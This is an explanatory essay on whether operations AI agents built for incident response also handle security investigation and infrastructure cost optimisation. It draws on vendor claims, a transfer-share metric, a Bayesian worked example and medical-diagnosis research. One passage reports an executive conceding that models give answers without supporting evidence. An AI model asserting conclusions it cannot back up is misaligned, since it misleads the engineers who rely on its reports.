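# Whether AI agents generalise across operational tasks: incident response, security investigation and infrastructure optimisation

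## The three kinds of work and what it means to generalise across them

Companies that offer a service over the internet need people to look after it once programmers have written it. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that Google has done this for over twenty years through a discipline called site reliability engineering (SRE), and many other firms now use the same name. The work consists of operational tasks, which involve software that is already running rather than writing new software.

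Developers have built AI agents for three kinds of operational task. Incident response means finding and fixing the cause of a failure or slowdown in a running service. Security investigation means using logs and other traces to work out whether an attack happened, how it happened and what it reached. Infrastructure optimisation means changing the configuration or code of running systems to cut cost or improve performance without breaking them. Several companies sell agents for this work, and some claim that an agent built for one of these tasks can also do the others.

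### What the three jobs look like

Incident response usually begins with an alert. Suppose a shop's payment service becomes slow an hour after its engineers released a new version, and monitoring software pages the engineer on call because response times have passed the company's own limit. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of the field. The first step is to look up what changed recently and who owns the service. The next is to run a few searches of the system's records, chosen to distinguish between the possible causes. Engineers call this process of tracing a symptom back to the change or fault that produced it root-cause analysis. At the end, the engineer hands over a cause and a remedy, which here might be switching the new feature off or sending customers' requests elsewhere.

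A security investigation begins with a suspicion. For example, an employee's account has signed in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning and created a new access key. Someone may have stolen the password, or the employee may be travelling. The investigation should produce an account of what happened, which may turn out to be innocent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, says that when a customer reports a concern, its investigative agent examines the log of actions in the customer's cloud account, each user's permissions, details of the servers, and spending patterns, which can reveal an intruder renting machines at the customer's expense. Slack's *Streamlining security investigations with agents* describes a system in which several agents acting as experts gather findings, and another agent, the Critic, checks their claims against the underlying results and assembles a timeline.

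Infrastructure optimisation often starts when the monthly bill for rented servers rises and someone asks whether the company needs them all. The worker compares what each machine costs with how much of it the software uses, then delivers a change or a request for one. Managing cloud spending in this way is called *FinOps*. *FinOps Agent* (2025) includes a complete run in which an agent gets recommended actions from Turbonomic, a commercial optimisation tool, and drafts work tickets to fit the servers to their actual load, adjust the rules for adding and removing capacity, and look for further savings. Because the recommendations come from Turbonomic, the run is better evidence that the agent can do clerical work than that it can judge what to cut.

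The three kinds of work overlap. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) describes a case at Microsoft where an alert reported that a language-model service was reusing less and less of its earlier computation. For one model, the reuse rate had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week. An agent traced the drop to one code change that had rearranged the order of the prompts. Wasted computation is a matter of cost, but this case had the form of an incident, with an alert, a specific cause and a repair. Much optimisation work has no such cause to find, as when servers have always been too big.

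### An agent at work

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before deciding what to do next.

sanchitmehta (2025), in *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*, gives an example short enough to follow from start to finish. The team behind Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, found that a deployment of its own infrastructure was failing, and asked the agent why. The agent read the deployment logs and found an error about a quota, a ceiling on how much of a resource one customer may use. It queried the limits on the team's subscription. It then looked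 up the right category of support request and filed a ticket, and by the next morning the team had an email confirming a higher quota.

Each of those steps was a tool call, in which the model writes the name of a tool and instructions for using it, ordinary software runs the command, and the output goes back to the model as text. In this run the main tool was Azure's command-line program, which accepts typed commands for almost everything in Microsoft's cloud.

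The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, instructions, memory, permissions and handling of context (the text available to the model at a given moment). The harness can determine whether a run succeeds. One internal log table at Microsoft had about 3,000 columns, and a handful of entries came to more than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A careless query filled the context, and the run ended in an error. The team changed the harness to save large outputs to a file, which the model can search and filter without reading it all.

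The deployment logs in the example are a form of telemetry, the records that running systems make about themselves. Logs are timestamped messages about single events, metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use, and request traces follow one customer's request from service to service. The subscription's quota was a fact about the account that no running program had recorded, so it was not telemetry. Agents generally need both telemetry and facts of this kind.

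### The claim and who makes it

The claim is that incident response, security investigation and infrastructure optimisation share one pattern of reasoning, in which the worker uses tools to gather evidence, forms hypotheses and validates them. On this view, an agent that does this well in one job can also do the others, including jobs nobody planned for.

Many of the people who say something like this sell such agents. Traversal's *Site Reliability Engineering (SRE) Is Having Its Claude Code Moment* makes the boldest claim. The company built its agent for root-cause analysis during live incidents and reports that it "generalized to every other task by default". Traversal supports this with accounts of how customers use the product but gives no scores. Xanthos, the founder of a competing firm, writes in *Resolve AI raises $125M Series A to scale AI for prod* that "the same agents can handle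 most production work", and his list includes diagnosing incidents, adjusting capacity and changing configurations.

Security investigation is missing from that list and from Traversal's examples of unplanned use. In Stack Overflow's *Your runbooks are obsolete in the age of agents* (2025), Resolve AI's chief executive does count security and compliance as part of running production systems, alongside on-call work and managing infrastructure for cost. But he says his company chose to concentrate on on-call troubleshooting. So the full claim, covering all three jobs, goes somewhat beyond what these sellers have written about their own products. They may be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to want independent measurements.

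Vendors also differ in how they build their agents. Microsoft's team began with more than fifty specialised agents, merged them into a few generalists, and found the result more reliable, according to sanchitmehta. AWS is adding separate agents for cost and networking, though they share context and connections with its main operations agent. Microsoft also offers customers of the same generalist product a specialist "security auditor" for investigating threats, according to *Subagents in Azure SRE Agent (preview)*.

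### Four meanings of "generalise"

Builders use "generalise" for several different achievements, and the most modest is coping with a new fault in a system the agent already knows. Microsoft's team complained that its early agent handled only the scenarios that engineers had prepared for. Later the team gave the agent source code, written procedures and notes from past investigations as ordinary files to search. sanchitmehta reports that, when faults were new to the agent, on-call engineers judged that 45% of its investigations had dealt with the real cause before this change and 75% after it. This is a large gain if the figure is right, but it comes from the company itself, without a count of incidents, and it covers only incident response. The quota episode is another example of this kind, since nobody had anticipated it but finding out why a deployment fails is still incident response.

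An agent may also have to work in a new organisation's systems, with unfamiliar tools, names and habits but familiar kinds of fault. When AWS announced "Expanded Use Cases" for its DevOps Agent, it meant that the agent could now do the same job, investigating incidents, in Microsoft's cloud and on customers' own premises. This kind of generalising is hard by itself. In McKinsey's *Resolve AI CEO Spiros Xanthos*, Xanthos says that even at coding, models become much less effective inside large companies, which run several generations of software and spread their records across many tools.

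Moving an agent to a new kind of task in the same systems leaves much of the telemetry the same but changes the question and what counts as a good answer. The agent that found out why the payment service was slow must now determine whether somebody broke into it, or whether it could run on half the servers. The claim about a shared pattern of reasoning is mainly about this kind of move. The boundary between kinds of task is partly a matter of judgement. Elastic, a software company, found that a single agent dealt well with security alerts from workstations, where investigations follow a consistent pattern, but that logs from outside software providers needed a more specialised method. The company moved to separate agents, even though both would ordinarily count as security work.

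Finally, training on one task may improve performance on another. Training changes the model itself, whereas a new tool or instruction changes only the harness. Resolve AI's *ResolveAI Labs* presents SRE-1, a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company trained it to find the root causes of production alerts using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and tested it on 49 difficult live production cases. Showing that the training generalised to a new kind of task would require testing SRE-1 on security investigations or cost problems and comparing its results with those of the same model before the training.

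Evidence for one of these achievements is often used to support claims about another. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an agent to go with it, says that testing on real incidents ensures that the agent can "generalize to the complexity of real-world environments". Success would show that the agent copes with unfamiliar faults and customers, but would not test whether it can investigate an intrusion. Traversal's *The AI SRE Landscape* describes "the same pattern" emerging in security and networking, by which it means a scheme for classifying products by how many platforms they cover and how complicated a workflow they can handle. The scheme may well fit security products too, but that would not show whether one agent can do both jobs.

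### Measuring transfer

Transfer, in what follows, means good performance on a kind of task for which the agent was neither designed nor trained. Measuring it takes three scores on the new task. Call the agent's original job A and the new one B. Besides the agent adapted to A, the test needs a specialist adapted to B, and a baseline, which is the same model with general tools and no adaptation to either job. The transfer share is the part of the specialist's advantage over the baseline that the agent from A also achieves:

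transfer share = (A-adapted agent's score on B − baseline's score on B) ÷ (B specialist's score on B − baseline's score on B)

In an invented example, an agent built for incident response solves 20 of 50 security investigations, the baseline solves 15, and an agent built for security solves 25. The transfer share is (20 − 15) ÷ (25 − 15), or one half, meaning that adapting an agent to incident response brought half the benefit that adapting it to security would have.

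The raw score of 20 could not have shown this. If the baseline had also solved 20, the share would be zero, because the general model would have done just as well without being adapted to incidents. If the baseline had solved 25 and the specialist 30, the share would be minus one, because adapting the model to incidents would have lowered its score by 5, as much as specialising in security raised it. A seller who reports only that its incident agent solved 20 security cases has not ruled out any of these possibilities.

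Comparing an agent's raw scores on two jobs also does not show whether it generalises, because one set of tasks may be harder. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) reports that the same model can do well on cost tasks and score near the bottom on reliability tasks. Without a baseline and a specialist for each kind of task, we can't tell how much of such a gap comes from a failure to transfer.

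The measure is unstable when the specialist barely beats the baseline, because the divisor is small, and it is undefined when the two are level. If the specialist in the example had solved 17 cases, one more case solved by the incident agent would raise the share by 0.5. A poor specialist also inflates the score of the agent from the other job. If the security agent had solved only 20 cases because its builders had spent just a weekend on it, the incident agent would score a perfect 1. This is a practical concern, since sanchitmehta concedes that some of Microsoft's earlier scores had measured how much engineering went into a scenario beforehand rather than how well the agent reasoned.

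A high transfer share can also come from improvements that aren't specific to incident response. For example, storing oversized outputs in files, as Microsoft's harness does, would help with almost any job that involves large logs. If the incident agent has that improvement and the baseline lacks it, the transfer share will include the benefit as if it had been learned from incidents. Giving all three agents the same general machinery removes this advantage, so the share depends on what the builders added specifically for incident response.

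## The argument from a shared pattern of reasoning

Without scores of that kind, the case for generalising rests on an argument about how people do the work. Builders usually give it in a sentence or two and leave a step out. Written in full, it goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: People do all three tasks by observing a system, forming hypotheses about it, choosing a query that would tell those hypotheses apart, and validating the one that remains.

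Premise 2: A language model with tools can carry out each of these steps.

Premise 3: Success in each job depends mostly on skill at these steps.

Conclusion: An agent that succeeds at one of the jobs will succeed at the others.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about skill, which builders seldom state. An agent could go through every step of a security investigation and still fail if success also depends on knowing which explanations are likely, how much harm a mistake would do or when to stop looking.

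### Where the pattern comes from

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes the pattern in full. It treats troubleshooting as an application of the hypothetico-deductive method, in which an investigator proposes possible causes, works out what they would expect to see if each were true, and then checks. They can compare each theory with the system's records, or make a controlled change to the system and observe the result.

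Suppose an application can't reach its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database is refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal, and a ping (a short message that the other machine should echo) may rule out a network failure. Google prefers tests with mutually exclusive results, so that one result supports some causes and eliminates others. It also advises testing the most likely causes first, while considering any risk the test poses to the system.

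Security staff work from similar advice. In its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells them to compare records from several sources. A network sensor may show that somebody attacked a machine but not whether the attack worked, which the machine's own logs may show. NIST also gives the example of an organisation that loses its internet connection every twelve hours for no known reason. Its staff would use the same resources to diagnose the problem whether or not an attacker was behind it. The guide's replacement, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), keeps the aim of establishing the sequence of events and the root cause.

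Among companies that build agents, Resolve AI comes close to stating the whole argument. Its *4 workflows to adopt AI agents, beyond code generation* sets out a plan to automate most tasks in incident management, operations, coding, security engineering, compliance and cost, starting with incidents. The company writes that to handle more than trivial or repeated incidents, an AI must form hypotheses from the symptoms and prove or disprove them with evidence, "just like humans do".

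A case that Google uses for teaching shows how widely the pattern can apply. A team whose application ran on App Engine, Google's service for hosting other people's software, reported that it had become nearly ten times slower and was using almost four times as much processor time. Extra traffic could not explain a slowdown that lasted for days, because the only spike had been brief. Nobody had released anything that Saturday, and other applications on the same infrastructure were fine. One developer noticed that a certain kind of database call had increased along with the delays, which suggested a missing index. But a missing index could not explain why images had also slowed down, because the application did not fetch them from the database.

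The cause was an automated security scanner. While testing the application for weaknesses, it had triggered an old bug in the access controls and left behind thousands of stray records, which the application then checked on every request. The investigators had started with a complaint about speed and resource use and traced it to a security tool by eliminating hypotheses. Google's engineers could not see inside the application's code, so they also needed the customer's developers, who knew the application, to add their own measurements. This is only one case, and Google simplified the story to make it easier to follow, but it supports the idea that the same steps can work in different jobs.

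There is reasonable evidence that models can carry out these steps, at least during incidents. Malesevic and Heiser describe AI Operator, a Google agent that forms and tests hypotheses about the causes of alerts and has run on thousands of incidents. Google also reports that, in controlled comparisons, giving engineers only a machine-written hypothesis with suggestions for checking it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Resolve AI used to script its investigations. Its *Failures That Led to 2x Agent Accuracy Improvement* reports that the scripts handled predictable patterns but failed on novel problems, and that by mid-2025 models had become reliable enough at calling tools to choose their own queries.

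The validation step is less reliable. In VentureBeat's *Resolve AI says the AI coding boom is breaking production systems*, Xanthos concedes that models "always try to give an answer", even when they lack the evidence for one. His company makes each agent cite the evidence for its hypothesis, so validation depends partly on the harness.

### A server at night

An invented case shows what the pattern does and doesn't determine. At two in the morning, a server's processor use and outgoing traffic both jump. The company knows from past experience that 70% of such jumps come from a faulty release, 28% from legitimate growth in use, and 2% from an intruder's program, which might be copying customers' data. These figures are base rates, meaning how often each cause is behind such jumps in general, before considering any evidence from this one.

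The agent lists the programs running on the server and finds one that nobody recognises. It needs the likelihood of this finding under each cause. An unknown program turns up 5% of the time if the cause is a faulty release or ordinary growth, perhaps because an engineer left a tool behind, and 80% of the time if there is an intruder. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each cause's base rate by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products, here 0.065. The results are the posteriors, the probability of each cause given the finding.

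| Cause | Base rate | Likelihood of the finding | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.54 |
| Legitimate growth | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| Intruder's program | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

(The posteriors add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) After the finding, an intrusion is about twelve times as probable as before, but the release is still more than twice as likely to be the cause. An agent asked for the most probable explanation should name the release.

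Suppose that isolating the server from the network costs 10,000 in lost business, whatever the cause turns out to be, and that a missed intrusion costs 200,000. The expected loss from doing nothing is the probability of an intrusion times 200,000, so the company should isolate the server when that probability is above 0.05. Before the agent found the program, the expected loss was 4,000, so it made sense to wait. It is now about 49,000, so the company should isolate the server even though a bad release is probably to blame.

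Now suppose the intruder disguises the program by giving it the name and behaviour of the company's backup software, so that the agent is equally likely to see the same evidence under all three causes. Multiplying every base rate by the same number and dividing by the total leaves the base rates unchanged. The agent chose a sensible query and read the result correctly, but it learned nothing about the cause. The probability of an intrusion remains 0.02, and the company leaves the server connected.

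Even a partial disguise can keep the probability of an intrusion below the threshold. A trace that appears in 12% of intrusions and 5% of other cases would raise that probability from 0.02 to only about 0.047. An agent that doesn't allow for disguise would do worse, because it would count a successful disguise as evidence against an intrusion. If it assumes that intruders' programs look unfamiliar 80% of the time, seeing only familiar ones will lower its estimate from 0.02 to about 0.004.

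### What the pattern leaves open

The steps themselves did not supply the base rates, which can differ from one machine to the next. Suppose an intruder is behind 20% of such jumps on a server whose data thieves have targeted before. With the same likelihoods, finding the unknown program would then raise the probability of an intrusion to 0.80. Google points out that a system's design can remove whole classes of failure. On a good distributed file system, for example, a slowdown is unlikely to come from one dead disk. Security alerts have their own base rates. NIST warns that an organisation may receive thousands or even millions of possible signs of attack in a day, and that even an accurate one, such as a report of a changed file, may have an innocent explanation like human error. An agent used to outages, where an alert usually means that something has broken, could easily bring the wrong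 expectations to security investigations.

The consequences of mistakes also differ. In a major outage, Google tells engineers to get the system working as well as it can before looking for the root cause, for instance by sending traffic elsewhere or switching off parts of the system. It also asks them to save logs and other evidence as they go. In a security incident, the quick remedy may do harm. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. If a handler disconnects the infected machine, the contact fails and the program encrypts everything on the disk. Isolation would then cost much more than the 10,000 in the example. Handlers may also want to watch an attacker for a while before intervening, and NIST tells them to weigh that against the need to recover quickly.

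A rule for when to stop is hard to carry over from one operational task to another. Malesevic and Heiser explain that Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after attempting a repair, then finishes if the alert has cleared. This rule is sensible for a faulty release but would be a poor one for an intrusion, because the alert will also clear when an intruder has finished copying files and stops producing traffic. NIST wants handlers to look for signs of compromise on other machines too, since an attack may otherwise continue there indefinitely. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* describes a similar error in medicine, "premature closure", a common error in which a clinician settles on a diagnosis without gathering enough information to rule out the others.

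A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that Bayes' rule works the same way for outages and intrusions, and that the comparison of costs has the same form. Only the numbers and the allowance for an opponent change. That is a fair answer, but an agent still needs the right numbers for each job, or at least a good sense of them, and skill at the steps doesn't provide them.

Optimisation fits this pattern less well, because the aim is to improve the system and there may be no cause to find. Suppose the jump at night did come from legitimate growth. The company now has to choose between a larger server, a second one, and a change to the software, and no log contains the answer. An engineer can phrase each option as a hypothesis ("a second server would cope with the load") and test it, much as Google's troubleshooters test a theory by changing the system. But a successful test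 shows only that the option works, and one that nobody has tried may be cheaper. In the App Engine case, Google advised the customer to move to machines with more processing power before anyone knew what was wrong. This made the application fast enough for its launch, though not as fast as the engineers wanted.

### Doctors who shared a method

Researchers have examined a similar argument about human experts. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka looked for a reasoning process that good diagnosticians use on any kind of case. If such a process existed, medical schools could teach it. Researchers in this period asked doctors and students to think aloud while questioning people trained to play patients.

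The doctors used the hypothetico-deductive method, forming one or a few possible diagnoses early in the conversation and then gathering information to confirm or refute them, but the students did the same. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that the experts stood out for the quality of their hypotheses, and that a person's performance on one case did not predict their performance on another. Later studies found this even when both cases came from the same specialty. Elstein called this content specificity.

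Servant-Miklos (2018), in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, reports that Elstein's team found no evidence that experts were better than novices at generating hypotheses, but did find that knowledge of the particular field made a substantial difference to solving the problem. Her account differs slightly from the previous one about the hypotheses, but both attribute the experts' advantage to what they knew. She also describes how the Dutch psychologist De Groot gave chess masters a problem in checkers and found them mediocre at it, presumably because their knowledge of chess positions didn't help.

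These results are evidence against the premise that success depends mostly on skill at the steps. If a doctor's success on one case doesn't reliably carry over to another in the same specialty, a shared method is a weak reason to expect an agent that handles outages well to handle intrusions well.

The medical school at McMaster University in Canada put the opposite view into practice. Between 1977 and 1984, it introduced a curriculum centred on solving patients' problems, influenced by the neurologist Howard Barrows, who believed that schools could teach clinical reasoning as a skill. McMaster dropped the curriculum in 1993, after many of its students had failed the national medical examination. This is at best suggestive evidence against Barrows's view, because the examination may have favoured factual knowledge and curricula differ in many ways at once.

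Elstein later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and a colleague, Schwarz, accepted that doctors solve most problems by recognising a familiar pattern or building a mental model of the case, both of which depend on knowledge. They wrote that one can separate problem-solving skill from its content "analytically, but not in practice".

This history comes from Schmidt, who was Barrows's main opponent in the dispute over how to teach medicine, and Servant-Miklos, who openly takes Schmidt's side. But the central finding doesn't depend on them. As early as 1985, another researcher, Christine McGuire, complained of a "mind-numbing torrent of studies" that kept reporting the same thing.

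Method still helps people who have the relevant knowledge. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, kidney specialists and trainees made better diagnoses when they combined their quick judgements with an analysis of their first hypotheses, although the most useful kind of analysis varied with experience. Google believes that engineers can learn troubleshooting and can investigate a problem with the generic process alone, but it usually finds this less efficient and effective than understanding how the system should work.

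In the medical research, students and experts both had the method, so it could not explain why the experts did better. This doesn't show that the method is useless. The same may be true of agents, since a current model with general tools will already form and test hypotheses without being adapted to incident response. If so, the pattern is part of the baseline and cancels out of the transfer share. Whatever the incident agent adds must then come from something else, such as better knowledge or more discipline about evidence.

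### Whether a model already has the knowledge

The defender's best reply is that a language model's training is broader than a doctor's. A kidney specialist faced with an unusual heart case hasn't spent years reading about hearts, but a model has trained on text about outages, intrusions and cloud bills, so it may already have the knowledge it needs when the task changes. Likewise, De Groot's chess masters had devoted themselves to one game, while a model can study more than one. In his interview with McKinsey, Xanthos makes the related argument that companies can increasingly build expertise in distributed systems into AI, and so need fewer specialists to respond when something breaks.

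The medical studies included only human participants, so they can't refute this claim. The claim is also plausible for publicly available knowledge. A model's training data probably contains more about how intruders disguise their programs than most engineers who look after payment services have read.

But some of the knowledge that decides a case isn't public. In the example of the server at night, the base rates described one company's machines, and the likelihood of 0.05 depended on how often its engineers leave unfamiliar programs on them. Google doesn't seem to think general knowledge is enough for its own systems. Malesevic and Heiser write that the company trains models further on its internal tools and common patterns of failure, and guides AI Operator with examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. Google's engineers also have an investigation tool that draws on more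 than a hundred automated troubleshooters, which product teams built for their own areas.

Resolve AI lists an in-depth understanding of the customer's whole production environment first among its requirements for an AI that can resolve incidents. When it announced its research laboratory, the company wrote that frontier models, the most capable available, get "surprisingly far" with infrastructure and then "hit a wall". Resolve AI sells a product meant to overcome this limit, so it has a reason to emphasise it, but the remark also casts some doubt on the idea that a model starts out knowing everything. A harness can supply some of the missing facts, but the agent's success in a new job then depends on whether someone has connected the right records.

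The defender's reply also changes the explanation for any success. If an agent built for incident response identifies the intruder's program because the underlying model was trained on accounts of similar attacks, the plain model would probably have identified it too, and the transfer share would be close to zero. A company that already owns the agent may not mind, since the work gets done, but one deciding whether to buy it for security work would want to try the plain model first.

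## Tools, access and local knowledge

A company that wants its incident agent to investigate a break-in must first let it read the sign-in records. An agent built to diagnose a slow payment service may have the service's logs and a list of recent releases, but no data on employees' accounts or the monthly server bill. However well it reasons, it can't reach a sound conclusion without the relevant evidence, and it can't shrink a server without permission to change it.

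*MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, divides a harness into three procedures. The first selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees at each step, the second carries out the model's chosen action and returns the result, and the third ends the run. Any of these can limit an agent to one kind of task. Its instructions may mention only the usual causes of outages, its tools may cover only performance data, and the agent may stop as soon as an alert clears.

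*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of broken production systems, varies agents' access from a full view of the code to a restricted set of commands. A high score with full access to the code would not show that the agent could succeed without that access.

### Microsoft's redesign

The team behind Azure SRE Agent didn't trust the model with live systems, so they first gave the agent a separate tool for each action, each with its own safeguards. Within two weeks the agent had more than 100 tools and a prompt that, in sanchitmehta's words, "read like a policy manual". It still failed on most problems that nobody had prepared it for, so the team tried two much broader tools. One could run any command in Azure's command-line program. The other could run any command in kubectl, the command-line program for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines.

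Encouraged by this, the team built a specialist agent for each Azure service. When an investigation went beyond an agent's area, the agent handed it to another. This worked well on a small scale, but with more than fifty specialists, problems that needed more than four handoffs almost always failed. Each agent could call only certain others, so a request might never reach the right specialist. Some agents passed work back and forth without making progress, and one agent with badly tuned instructions could confuse the rest. Specialists also kept investigating symptoms in their own area when the cause was elsewhere. A human Kubernetes engineer usually knows enough about networks to suspect a routing fault, but these agents lacked such overlapping knowledge.

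By December 2025, the team had merged the specialist agents into a few generalists with five core tools and moved specialist knowledge out of the prompts into files the agents could read when needed. It also had the agents write short programs to analyse metrics instead of reading thousands of numbers. Metrics had been the largest source of tool failures, and the team reports no failures from metrics after this change.

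The agent could investigate and mitigate about half of all incidents by itself for many of Microsoft's internal teams. But when the developers asked why it did much better in some scenarios than others, they found that people had prepared for the successful ones by hand, writing response plans for particular incidents, building agents for known failures and writing log queries in advance. sanchitmehta says that on anything new, "the agent had nowhere to start".

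The next redesign gave the agent a shell, which is a program that runs commands, and its file system of source code, procedures and past notes. The agent could now install software during an investigation and retrieve the version of the code that was running when an incident began. sanchitmehta credits the file system with the rise from 45% to 75% in the share of novel incident investigations that addressed the real cause.

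Without a count of incidents, we can't tell how precise these percentages are. If the on-call engineers had judged 20 incidents before the change and 20 after it, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true gain between about 1 and 59 percentage points. With 200 in each group, the range would be about 21 to 39.

The team also doesn't report running the old and new harnesses on the same incidents with the same model, so easier incidents or a better model could account for part of the rise. The engineers who judged the investigations worked for teams that used the agent and may have known which version they were judging, and sanchitmehta mentions no outside check. The account is still good evidence that the first designs were brittle, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures. It is weaker evidence for the size of the improvement, and it gives no scores for the uses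 the team lists outside incident response.

### Tools that models already know

sanchitmehta's explanation for the success of the broad tools is that models had already learned them. Public text is full of examples of kubectl and Azure commands, and of developers searching files, so a model can use these tools without much instruction. A custom tool with an invented name hides the familiar command from the model.

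If this is right, command-line tools should carry over well from one operational task to another. One Azure program can show how large a server is, who has permission to use it and what has recently changed. An agent that learned to use this program for outages would not need a new tool to look for an intruder's access key or an oversized server, though it would need permission to read the records.

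*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 failures in live test systems, tested an agent designed for incidents alongside two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The coding agents had no custom tools for querying metrics, so they found the addresses of the monitoring systems and wrote their own commands to query them. Across the agents, between 60% and 72% of tool calls were kubectl commands that only read information. Two widely documented commands, which show a component's state and its logs, made up about 87% of these read-only calls.

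*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Vercel, a cloud company, cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 without changing the model, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Neither result isolates the effect of familiarity, because a broad tool also lets the agent do more and a short list of tools is easier to choose from. A better test would give the model an equally broad command-line program with unfamiliar names.

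A well-known command can still do harm if the person or agent running it doesn't know the system. *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) describes a 2017 outage of Amazon's storage service. An operator followed a written procedure to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing, but mistyped an input and removed many more. Those servers also supported two other subsystems, one of which held the location of every stored object in the region. Both needed a full restart, which took hours. The command itself was sound, but the operator didn't know how much depended on those servers.

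### Knowledge that stays inside one company

The local knowledge that companies rarely publish includes which services call which others, what the columns in a log mean, who owns each service and how it has failed before. Microsoft's team found that models wrote queries with made-up log table names and guessed columns, and sent them to the wrong group of machines. Giving the agent the source code that writes the logs made its queries much more reliable. When early users asked the agent which team it handled incidents for, it could not answer. The harness now starts each investigation with a list of connected systems, the code repositories, an index of past notes and a map of the customer's resources.

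Local knowledge loses its value when an agent moves to another company, but much of it remains useful for other tasks at the same company. A map of which services use the payment database helps an engineer trace a slowdown. It also shows what an intruder in that database might reach next, and which services would suffer if someone halved its number of servers. Records of past incidents are less useful across tasks, since a history of faulty releases contains little about how intruders behave.

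An agent already installed for incident response could have a head start on security investigation and cost optimisation simply because it is connected to the company's systems. A fair test of transfer would give the baseline the same map of those systems and the same connections.

Beckett argues that more is missing from public material than facts about particular companies. Open-source programmers publish a description of what their software should do, the code, and automated tests for it. Operations has configuration files, written procedures, dashboards and incident reports, but nothing links them in a form that a machine can check. Whether an action was right depends on when it was taken, since a release that is safe on a quiet day may be disastrous during a partial outage. Companies also have good reasons to keep this material private, because their procedures would help attackers and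 their incident reports reveal weaknesses.

He makes exceptions for work whose results software can check, including capacity forecasting, speeding up database queries and comparing access permissions. These examples come from optimisation and security as well as reliability. If he is right, an agent might do well at the checkable parts of all three jobs and badly at the rest, so its abilities wouldn't follow the boundaries between the jobs.

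Beckett offers an argument and examples rather than measurements, and SREGym is a partial counterexample. It breaks a running application in a known way, then automatically checks whether the agent has restored it. Its 90 problems are a small part of what it can generate, since Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable combinations of a fault and a component. Beckett would probably answer that test systems lack real traffic and half-finished changes, which he considers enormously expensive to reproduce. That reply seems fair for decisions about risky changes on a busy day, but less fair for faults such as a missing setting or a wrong port number.

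### Memory and its limits

Developers can also let the agent collect local knowledge as it works. Microsoft's first memory system searched notes from past sessions using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The team found that this similarity was a poor guide to what mattered in a diagnosis, because descriptions of a symptom and its cause may use quite different words. It replaced the system with text files that the agent reads and updates itself, including separate files on who owns the service, how to query its logs and how it has failed.

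Google still uses embeddings. Malesevic and Heiser describe AI Insights, a system that extracts lessons from Google's past incidents and makes them available to agents. It also labels each incident with risk categories, which agents can consult before attempting a repair. Neither company has reported a comparison that would show which approach works better.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests what memory adds to an agent that resolves incidents. After resolving each incident, the agent writes a playbook, a set of repair instructions with blanks for details such as the name of the affected service. It also writes a detector, a small program that checks the running system for signs of the same fault. The researchers let the agent build up its memory over 50 incidents, froze that memory, and compared the agent with one that had none.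 They used 30 incidents that repeated earlier kinds of fault with different details and 30 with entirely new kinds.

On the repeated faults, memory cut the median resolution time from 584 seconds to 282. It didn't raise the share of incidents solved, which was 60% with memory and 63% without, a difference of one incident. On new faults, the agents with and without memory both solved 57%. The detectors suggested a playbook in 9 of these 30 cases and were wrong each time, but the agent checked the suggestions and rejected them. The median incident used about 18% more tokens with memory. In this experiment, memory helped the agent repeat work faster but didn't help it solve new faults, which is a poor sign for using a memory of outages in a security investigation.

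The form of the memory also mattered. In a longer series of incidents, Li and colleagues tested an agent that stored plain histories and retrieved those with similar symptoms. It solved fewer incidents than an agent with no memory, because different faults often have similar symptoms. When the model searched the histories itself, it tended to settle on the first one that seemed relevant, even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. This supports Microsoft's decision to abandon its original system, though Google's system extracts lessons from incidents and may avoid some of these problems.

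*OpsMem* (2026) reports a small gain in accuracy when an agent adds to its memory after each incident. Over 120 incidents handled in order, this agent made nine more exactly correct diagnoses than a version whose memory stayed fixed. The difference was zero in the first thirty incidents, then three, one and five in the later groups of thirty. This pattern is consistent with slow learning, but the numbers are too small to show a steady trend.

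Memories also go out of date. When a service changes, an old note about it can mislead the agent, and two sessions may write conflicting notes in the same file. Microsoft's team relies on dates and on marking entries as obsolete, and sanchitmehta calls the problem unsolved. *Incident Memory* (2026), which builds playbooks from recorded sequences of repairs, has a similar weakness. If an infrastructure change makes a playbook worse, the only sign the system can detect is that fewer new records support it. Li and colleagues' detectors offer some protection because they check the system's current state before suggesting an old remedy.

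### The case for specialists

Xanthos of Resolve AI, by contrast, told McKinsey that general models are very powerful but that production systems are "extremely specialized environments" that need models and agents designed for them. To capture local knowledge, the company builds a model of each customer's environment and a memory of what happens there.

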